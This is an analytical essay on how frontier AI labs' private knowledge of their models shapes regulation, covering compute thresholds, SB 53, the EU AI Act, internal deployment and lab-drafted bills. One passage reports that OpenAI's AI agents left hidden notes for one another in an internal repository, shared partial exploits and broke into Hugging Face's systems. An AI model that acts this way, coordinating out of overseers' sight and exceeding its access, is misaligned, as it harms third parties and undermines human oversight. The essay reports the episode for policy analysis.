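Dye's account fits frontier labs well, especially on dangerous capabilities, because a regulator often can't tell whether a lab has tested for them. Training compute is close to the case in which unraveling leads firms to disclose, since everyone knows the lab has the figure.

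Even under a legal duty to disclose, firms in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) weigh the cost of complying against the chance and cost of getting caught. Franke and Simons (2023) extended Dye's earlier model by requiring firms to disclose if their value falls below a threshold, with imperfect enforcement. The worst firms disclosed because the law required it and the best disclosed to stand out, while those in the middle kept quiet. The comparable pattern in AI would be silence from labs whose models fall just short of a reporting trigger. Regulators can also try screening, which means offering firms a set of options designed so that their choice reveals what they know.

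### Expertise as a gift to allies

In the account so far, the lab influences the rule by managing what the regulator believes. But political scientists have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, so much lobbying doesn't seem aimed at changing minds. Campaign contributions also seem too small to be bribes. One study of American farm groups put the price of a vote on the 1985 farm bill at only $180 in extra contributions.

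*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists help their allies in the legislature do more about an issue without changing those allies' opinions. Legislators care about many issues but have too little time and staff for most of them. Lobbyists are specialists who give their allies free research, draft text and information about how colleagues will vote.

Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant. Suppose a senator's staff has 40 hours a week and puts a quarter of whatever time it has into an AI bill. If a lab did 10 hours of the office's general work, the staff would spend only 2.5 more hours on the bill and the rest on other things. If the lab instead supplied an hour of expert help for every hour the staff spent on the bill, the staff would still put in 10 hours and the bill would get 20. The same 10 hours of help would add four times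 as much work on the bill because the office could use it only on the lab's issue.

A lab can influence rules without lying, by choosing which legislators to help. A lobbyist who wants the same thing as a legislator does best by giving good advice, and a reputation for deception can end a lobbyist's career. But the lab's private knowledge can guide its choice of whom to help. If it knows that its next model will fall outside the definition in one senator's bill and inside the definition in another's, it can lend its engineers to the first senator. Everything the engineers say may be true, but their help leaves the first bill better drafted and better defended than the second.

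Hall and Deardorff describe the result as a paradox: "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." The legislator acts on sincere convictions and is grateful for the help, but issues whose supporters can afford lobbyists get more attention than the rest. Public interest groups can provide the same help, and some have a better reputation for accuracy, but businesses have far more money to spend on it. Carpenter and Moss's proposed test of capture would be hard to apply here, since the industry's help and the legislator's own goals both move policy in the same direction.

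Hall and Deardorff acknowledge a limit to their theory: they expect lobbyists to turn to persuasion when a legislator has only weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Many legislators have not yet formed firm opinions about AI, and all three conditions could easily hold for a major AI bill. The cheap-talk model would then apply again. Hall and Miler later extended the theory beyond Congress to regulatory agencies, arguing that lobbyists subsidise legislators who challenge agencies' decisions. A company that loses an argument with an agency can therefore equip a friendly legislator to reopen it.

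### More detail than an agency can read

Agencies are short of time too, and a firm can use that without favouring anyone. Milgrom considered a version of his game in which the listener can absorb only a few pieces of evidence. The informed party then reports only its most favourable results. A sceptical listener can still infer that the missing results are no better than the worst one reported, but doesn't learn what they are. If a lab has run 200 tests and an official has time to understand ten, it matters a great deal which ten are chosen.

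The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that a party can also gain control of a rule by supplying far more information than it needs to make its point. American agencies have to consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and those comments can be any length, whereas appeal courts limit the length of briefs. Letters, meetings, technical appendices and threats to sue pile up over the life of a rule, and the agency's staff fall behind. Many public interest groups drop out because following the argument costs more each month and the issues become too technical to explain to donors. The agency is left with a lopsided record and a credible threat of litigation from only one side.

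Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone, whereas older accounts of capture require officials who are weak or hoping for a job in the industry. Because firms may not intend it, information capture would often fail Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's limits on toxic air pollution, which covered more than 100 industries. Before the agency proposed a rule, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Industry also supplied about 81% of the formal comments, and public interest groups 4%. Changes between the proposed and final rules favoured industry over the public interest by four to one. The agency later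 revised about 70% of the rules, most of them several times.

These figures show a huge imbalance in participation, most of which builds up before the public sees a draft. They are weaker evidence of overload. Firms know their own factories, and some of the changes they won may have corrected real mistakes. The four-to-one ratio would also be much the same if industry had persuaded the agency with good arguments, or done work that the agency lacked the staff to do. To separate these explanations, researchers would need an independent judgment of which changes improved the rule.

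Wagner's argument applies better to agency rules than to statutes, because legislators have no duty to read the submissions they receive. It also complicates the case for disclosure, because a regulator that demands every test log from every lab may end up with a record that only the labs have the staff to interpret.

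## How thresholds and definitions let private knowledge into a rule

The definitions in an AI rule determine which companies and models it covers, and several of them depend on facts that only the lab knows. A lab that can tell from a draft that its next model will fall outside the rule can stay exempt without arguing for any change to the wording. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS compared American state bills with rules abroad up to June 2026 and found continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope.

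### Which operations count

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses a systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties.

A lab knows how many operations it used, but the legal total also depends on which operations the definition includes. California's definition, as given in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to train it further. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. Now suppose the lab uses the first model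 to produce training material for a new model, which it trains with 9 × 10^25 operations. The new model may well be better than the old one, but on a natural reading its total is below the threshold.

Labs do train models by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI pointed out in a 2025 essay that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. The EU does count compute spent on generating synthetic training data. If California's definition also included "the training of any model used to produce its training data", many more models would cross the threshold. Epoch AI wrote the essay with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, and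 Google DeepMind has a stake in how lawmakers set thresholds, but outsiders can check these examples.

### The Claude models below 10^26

Some of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan put below 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The figure therefore covers roughly the same work as California's definition.

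Anthropic as a company almost certainly does not escape SB 53. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, at least one model above the threshold, and a "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread who estimates training compute, thinks Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10^26. If even one model did, Anthropic owes the duties that attach to a developer. But many of those duties concern only the developer's *frontier models*, so a smaller model can drop out of them:

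| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Effect on a model under 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | The company still owes a framework, but it need not cover this model |
| Give employees an anonymous way to report concerns | Large frontier developers | The channel must exist anyway |
| Send the state confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | The summaries can leave this model out |
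| Publish a transparency report at or before deployment | All frontier developers, for each new or substantially modified frontier model | No report is due |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers | Probably no report, unless a frontier model was also involved |

The clearest loss is the transparency report, which would have listed the model's intended uses and restrictions and, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, the results of any catastrophic risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators in it. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish any of this for these models, though it can do so voluntarily. Far fewer models would fall below the EU's threshold, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is at nine times that threshold. But Kaplan added that many of the models used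 "considerably less" than 10^26, so some could conceivably fall below the EU's threshold too.

The gap in California's law came from a late amendment. In September 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the ways the bill's author had narrowed it, including by excluding foundation models that did not meet the compute threshold. A foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size, so the amendment in effect replaced "foundation" with "frontier" in the clauses that attach duties to models. The broader wording could have kept a large developer's smaller models within the law. The legislature foresaw part of the problem. In its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further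 legislation. But Kaplan's disclosure concerned a large company with some models at the frontier.

Outsiders had expected coverage to grow. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the statute, warned that more models could cross the threshold over time and bring in more developers. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would have put them well above the law's threshold of 10^26. After Kaplan's post, he thought versions 4.5 to 4.8 had probably stayed below it.

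Part of his error may come from how chips represent numbers. A chip can usually do about twice as many calculations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and Nvidia's Rubin chips can do 4.4 times as many. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between formats. The same chips running for the same time can therefore produce very different totals under the law, depending on the developer's choice of format, which outsiders can't see.

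The threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve, even if the number stays the same. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, when Kaplan published his post 14 months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, 10^26 operations could train a model as capable as one that would have taken about 8 × 10^26 at the signing. Anyone could have seen that general trend, but only the labs knew where their own next models stood.

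The disclosure does not show that Anthropic knew its 2026 models would fall below the thresholds when lawmakers drafted them. The 10^26 figure goes back at least to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, more than two years before the company released these models. By autumn 2025 Anthropic presumably had plans for some of the models, but those plans may have changed. Supporting a stronger claim would require dated training plans and a record of what the company told the drafters.

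The timing did affect California's review of its definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and stopped taking public comments for this first review on June 1, 2026. Kaplan's figure became public six months after comments closed and four weeks before the deadline for recommendations. The comment form also told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information.

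### Reasoning models and the first thresholds

A similar gap between what a lab was developing and what lawmakers were measuring opened in 2023. Biden's order came out that October. In November, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project, by then called Strawberry, was meant to improve the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. Seventeen days later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10^26.

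Reasoning models make the compute thresholds less effective because they improve greatly with relatively little extra training. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of o1 that computes for longer before answering and was probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of the compute spent on GPT-4o's pretraining. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could receive a tenth more and reach only 9.9 × 10^25, still under the American thresholds. California counts reinforcement learning operations but weights them the same as pretraining operations, although each reinforcement learning operation may add much more capability.

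Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. If that reading of sparse data is right, OpenAI had an advantage even over other labs, and legislators had little chance of learning what it knew on their own.

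How much OpenAI knew in 2023 is harder to establish. Its researchers had a promising method, but they may not have known how cheaply it would work or how much it would improve their models. Reuters had also reported that the project existed, so an attentive drafter could have asked about it. Neither report shows that OpenAI kept quiet about Q* to influence a threshold.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

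Labs change their models between releases, and SB 53 requires a separate transparency report for a substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. The law leaves much of the meaning of "substantially" to the developer. A large frontier developer must describe in its published framework how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require disclosure.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT, describes a hypothetical lab that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the system may have very different capabilities, even though each change was small enough for the lab to call immaterial. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a comparable weakness. It refers to concrete changes, such as access to additional tools,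 but a provider reassesses a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds, and the provider itself judges whether those grounds exist.

Version numbers don't help outsiders much. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, rather than a new model trained from scratch, but he can't check. A drafter could make the clause depend less on the lab's judgment by requiring each version to be compared with the last one the lab assessed, instead of the previous day's version, so that thirty small changes would count together.

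### Use inside the company

Kwon and Casper found gaps in how all four frameworks they compared treat internal deployment: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

The federal bill has the widest gap because it defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A lab that keeps a model for its own research would arguably still have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which wouldn't affect a lab that only uses the model internally. If "deploy" included use by the lab's own staff, the ban would apply to that model too.

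California and New York also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but both add separate duties for internal use, in nearly identical language. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a frontier model or uses it "extensively internally". Neither statute defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work, and only the lab has figures for any of these. A lab could let 50 researchers run a model day and night and argue that this was limited use. The lab would have less room for that argument if the duty applied once a model starts training its successor or can change the company's production code.

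The EU's AI Act may cover more of labs' internal use of AI than it appears to. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act's rules for general-purpose *models* refer only to placing them on the market, but under one of its recitals, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Labs usually connect internal models to tools and company data, so Kwon and Casper expect most of these models to fall under the Act. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial AI development should not qualify.

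They also say that for internal-only systems European regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of a lab's safety process, because the detailed model reports are due only when a lab places a model on the market. But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should arguably be due as well. Until a regulator or court settles this, a lab can choose the narrower reading of "placing on the market".

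Enforcement is circular too, because a regulator needs to know a company's training compute, capabilities and uses of its models to establish that a law applies, but often can't compel the company to provide this information until it has done so. New York partly solves this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The resulting register lists the companies but not their internal models. California has no register, so the state can't tell whether a company that stays silent has no covered model or a very capable one.

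### The date duties begin

A rule's start date can decide whether it covers a model, and labs keep their release schedules private. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A lab with a model almost ready in July 2025 could gain two years to comply by releasing it a few weeks early. Only that lab could tell the drafters how many of its models a later cut-off would exempt.

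California's definition applies earlier in development. It covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, so the law can apply from the start of a training run rather than months into it. But an intention is hard to prove. A lab that plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law until it decides to cross the threshold, and the state has no independent way to learn of that decision.

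The revenue test adds a delay for fast-growing companies because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A lab whose sales pass $500 million in March does not become a large frontier developer until the following January, and until then it may use a powerful model internally without sending the state a quarterly summary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test in July 2025 to avoid overburdening startups, according to its analysis. The later increase to $500 million lengthened the period in which a growing lab has only the lighter duties.

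### Compute as a first filter

Despite these weaknesses, Epoch AI defends using compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to measure how dangerous they are. Labs decide roughly how much compute a model will get before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the measure allows comparisons between companies. The most capable models will also probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on compute.

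Kaplan's disclosure weakens this defence for individual models, since some that advanced the frontier fell below 10^26, but it matters less when compute is used to identify *developers*. One model above the threshold is enough to bring Anthropic under SB 53, and a rule could then cover every capable model that such a developer trains or uses. Epoch AI likewise suggests that policymakers consider regulating organisations, which would avoid some disputes over what compute includes. A company that reached the frontier without ever training a model above the threshold would still escape, so the threshold has to be low enough to make that unlikely. If crossing it leads only to a closer look, a threshold that is too low creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a dangerous model could go unexamined if it is too high.

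The alternatives give labs more discretion. Kwon and Casper note that a rule based on what a system does would track risk better, but would rely on reports that regulators cannot easily verify. They suggest one trigger that would be harder to game, a limit on the total compute a lab spends *running* an internal model, but concede that it may not track risk directly. Anthropic prefers a combination of tests that measure what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring and how much AI development they carry out, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A regulator would learn more from these tests than from an operation count, but the evidence for all of them originates inside the lab, which is presumably why the proposal also gives independent evaluators access to the labs' internal processes.

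California's reviewers must consider whether people other than the developer can verify a definition, how simple it is to apply, and how early a company can tell that it is covered. Compute does well on all three if an auditor can see the training logs, but an outsider without them can be far off, as Nesov's estimate for Opus shows. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published 16 days before Kaplan's post, call for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would make the threshold less important.

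## How labs have taken part in drafting AI rules since 2023

A lab can benefit from a gap in a definition without having put it there. To show that private knowledge shaped a rule, a researcher has to establish what the lab knew, what it asked for and how the drafters responded. Since 2023 there has been plenty of evidence of what labs asked for, in open letters, published proposals and one leaked bill, but outsiders rarely find out what a lab knew when it asked.

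A lab's request is better evidence that it is acting on private knowledge when ordinary self-interest would not explain the request. Almost any AI company would like lower costs, less liability and one national rule in place of many state ones, whatever its unreleased models can do, so requests for these are poor evidence. An unusual clause therefore deserves more attention than a merely lenient one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has tailored a draft to a secret test result. If 95% of labs doing this would ask for lighter liability, and 80% of other labs would too, seeing that request raises the estimate only to 23%. If half of the tailoring labs but only 2% of the others would ask for a particular odd exemption, seeing that request instead raises the estimate from 20% to 86%.

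The test will miss some cases, because a lab with something to hide has good reason to make requests that other companies would make anyway. It can also influence a draft by keeping quiet, which leaves no request to examine.

### What interviews and news articles can establish

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry might capture American regulation. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Most of them pointed to the same few channels of influence:

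| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (steering research or promoting particular researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling or selectively releasing what the company knows) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Information management is the channel closest to private knowledge about models, and about half the experts mentioned it. The counts measure how many experts identified a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Advocacy is easier to notice than a test result that a company never disclosed, so the ranking may partly reflect what experts can see. The interviews also predate SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so they aren't evidence of how those laws were drafted.

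*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers. Seven experts compiled the list from articles and earlier research, meeting weekly for ten months. The team then counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

That total depends heavily on which articles they read. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves because the articles concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Labeling the articles also required considerable judgment. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and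 none of the same ones for 35, then settled the differences by discussion.

The list is also broad. It counts lobbying as a mechanism of capture even if no policy changed, while Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not address whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Their catalogue of tactics reported by journalists is useful for deciding where to look. None of the 27 mechanisms is specifically about unreleased models. The closest is hiding or minimising risks, but successful cases would not be reported in the news.

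The sample also included, though fairly rarely, the argument that lawmakers misunderstand the technology and that companies "are better placed to uncover problems." This is usually true for an unreleased model, so the argument is hard for an official to reject.

### SB 1047 and the European code

Labs argued publicly over SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, so their part in it is unusually well documented. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote an open letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, asking him to focus it on penalizing companies that caused catastrophes and to cut back enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions in August. The amended bill no longer created a state agency for frontier models, and the attorney general could seek civil penalties only once a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic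 then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks.

Ordinary self-interest is enough to explain Anthropic's requests. A careless lab would want less enforcement before harm occurs, but so would a careful lab that did not trust a new agency to judge its precautions. OpenAI wrote its letter opposing the bill three weeks before it released its first reasoning model. The model weakened the case for the bill's compute threshold, and OpenAI could have used that knowledge against the bill, but it left this out of its public case, probably for reasons of commercial secrecy.

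The European Union took a more formal route with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Between autumn 2024 and July 2025, independent chairs wrote successive drafts, took comments from around a thousand participants, and held separate workshops with the companies that make the models. Birhane and colleagues, relying on earlier critics, say that the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Private knowledge is not needed to explain this change, because any large provider would prefer an optional duty to a binding one, and outsiders can study many harms to human rights, such as discrimination, in products already on the market. Private knowledge could have mattered more for the clauses on dangerous capabilities, but to test this, researchers would need records of what each company told the chairs about its unreleased models.

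### The June order and the August framework

The White House order of early June 2026 directed officials to create a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. It gave the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models count as "covered", and allowed the government to classify the benchmarking used to decide. On August 4 the administration presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the framework's contents from other press reports and people familiar with the talks, one of whom said only a handful of companies were in the room.

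By these accounts, the process works as follows:

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they are at the state of the art and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition.
- A company may hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release. It should submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible, and not an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training).
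- Officials from several parts of the administration review the model in a high-security environment that logs all access. The company's own employees have limited access to it during the review.
- "Trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, but the list of partners is secret.

A lab with private knowledge might want the preference for launch-ready models more than any other clause. A review that starts a month before release comes after much of the internal use, so officials would learn little about what the model did while the lab was building or using it. But there are also ordinary reasons for the clause. An early checkpoint may lack the public version's safeguards, and evaluators who test one may have to repeat their work. No one outside the talks knows whether a lab asked for the clause. In Nolan's account, the government told the companies what to submit.

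However, the limit on employees' access makes it seem unlikely that the labs simply dictated the text, because a lab that relies on an unreleased model for its own research would lose up to a month of that help. A lab whose staff had already moved on to a newer model would lose much less, though, and only the lab would know whether they had.

The omission of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is even harder to interpret. Avoiding a review could help their developers catch up, but some of those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The omission also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. A closed lab could have asked for the omission to gain an advantage, or resisted it because it spares rivals a review.

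There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew the exact test for dangerous hacking skills could train a model to score just below the limit. That hardly explains why the public can't see the list of trusted partners or the general rules, and it is a poor reason to brief the leading labs, whose models the government wants to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

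This episode is the hardest to assess from the record. Without the text, its earlier drafts or notes of the meetings, outsiders cannot match a clause to a request, let alone to what a lab knew. The secrecy also gives the briefed companies an advantage over smaller ones, which must plan their products around a rule they have not read.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On June 2, within about a day of the order, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. Khan (2026) examined it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, Congress would adopt the main duties in state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then preempt (override) those laws. The plan would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

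OpenAI went further than the White House by proposing a mandatory evaluation before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the company could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Companies would also publish reports on how they evaluate severe risks, redacted to protect security and trade secrets. An independent auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Khan notes that the audit would not check whether the report was complete or the redactions were justified.

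The blueprint leaves out many of the terms that would give the law force. It never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the phrase. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it measures. Khan accepts that the government lacks the necessary access, methods and staff, but points out that it could acquire them and do the work itself.

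All of this can be explained without private knowledge. A company would naturally prefer an evaluator that cannot stop a release, and a lab trying to protect a particular model would gain more from a precise definition that narrowly excluded it than from a definition left blank. Private knowledge could still matter when the blanks are filled in. If the companies help decide how CAISI measures self-improvement, they will use internal data that CAISI does not have. One part of the blueprint goes against OpenAI's narrow interest because it would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, though Khan finds this part too vague to enforce as written.

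In this case, unusually, outsiders know when something was happening inside the lab. Nolan relays an account of a conference talk in which two OpenAI researchers explained how the company's AI agents came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents working on an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used such notes to share partial exploits and divide up work. OpenAI published its blueprint about four weeks after the first notes.

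There is little evidence connecting the notes to the blueprint's choice to time evaluations to a model's release, although such evaluations would do little about a model that breaks out during internal testing. The blueprint asks companies to evaluate their models for loss of control and misalignment, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to keep the subject off the agenda. State laws had already tied many of their duties to release. The researchers reconstructed the sequence of events afterwards, and their account does not establish when anyone at OpenAI noticed the notes or whether the people writing the blueprint had heard of them. Dated internal messages could establish both.

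### Anthropic's draft bill

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed tests under the framework, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In the autumn, the company circulated a version written as a bill to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and it dismayed people who had expected Anthropic to ask for strong rules.

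Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

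Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected many of the objections. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered critics in a long post that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces and disputes. The main points were these:

| Provision | Objection | Anthropic's reply |
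|---|---|---|
| A court decides whether to block a model, "without deference" to the department or the evaluators | The court must weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not mention the harm of failing to block it (Nathan Calvin, Encode) | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government can never use the power |
| Blocking requires a risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties | The threshold is too high (Mowshowitz) | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to revisit them |
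| Evaluators need no licence, and labs may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | They will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit (Charlie Bullock, LawAI) | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| Federal law displaces state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | A law that displaces state rules should at least be able to evolve, and this one gives the department no power to set standards (Nat Purser, AVERI) | The wording on preemption was "not precise enough", and Anthropic will revise it |

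Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, objected to the whole exercise in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), calling it a bad joke to treat such a bill as a way to empower the government. Anthropic says congressional offices had asked to see its ideas as legislative text. If so, this closely resembles the help that Hall and Deardorff describe, in which a company supplies scarce drafting labour to legislators who already want to act. An office can ask for that help in good faith and still start from the company's text.

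The best defence of the draft is that it guards against arbitrary executive power, because a court would make the government give reasons before it could ban a company's main product. Anthropic had recent experience of such power when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its model Fable. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the controls in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public and created a de facto licensing regime. LawAI thought that whether the decision was wise depended on disputed claims about how serious the model's vulnerability was. Anthropic also had reason to fear that politics might influence such decisions. In May 2025 it annoyed White House officials by lobbying Congress against a bill, backed by President Trump, that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's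 big bill*).

Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but would reverse the order, letting the government block a model first and the company then quickly challenge the decision in court. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they do today with urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that even for workplace hazards, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the company. They disagree largely about who should bear the risk of a mistake while a court considers the evidence. If the department wrongly blocks a model, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a product. If a dangerous model stays available, the harm may be impossible to undo, and Cimino's comparison works less well for risks of that size.

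Another difficulty with the defence is that accounts of the draft differ. Cimino wrote that it would leave export controls and other national security powers intact. The government used export controls against Fable, so on his reading it could do so again, while the department responsible for safety would face a stricter test. Stanciuc, however, reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. If that bar covers export controls, the draft would protect against a repeat of the Fable decision but remove a tool the government might need. Courts would have to decide which reading was correct unless Anthropic clarified the text.

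Fear of a hostile administration could also explain why the draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards, since officials could rewrite them to punish one company. That fear is a weaker explanation for letting evaluators certify themselves, because Congress could give the job of licensing them to a body with some independence from the president.

Every published provision can be explained without assuming that Anthropic drew on private knowledge. The figures of $1 billion and 50 casualties can't have come from a secret test in 2026, because they match a California law signed in 2025. Anthropic could still have chosen to keep them because of what it knew about its newest models, but a company looking for familiar and politically safe numbers would have done the same. The provisions on the subjects Anthropic knows best are also among the strongest. Hashim, though highly critical,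 thinks the draft handles company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. Anthropic has more experience of these problems than any congressional office, and it seems to have used that experience to ask for more regulation.

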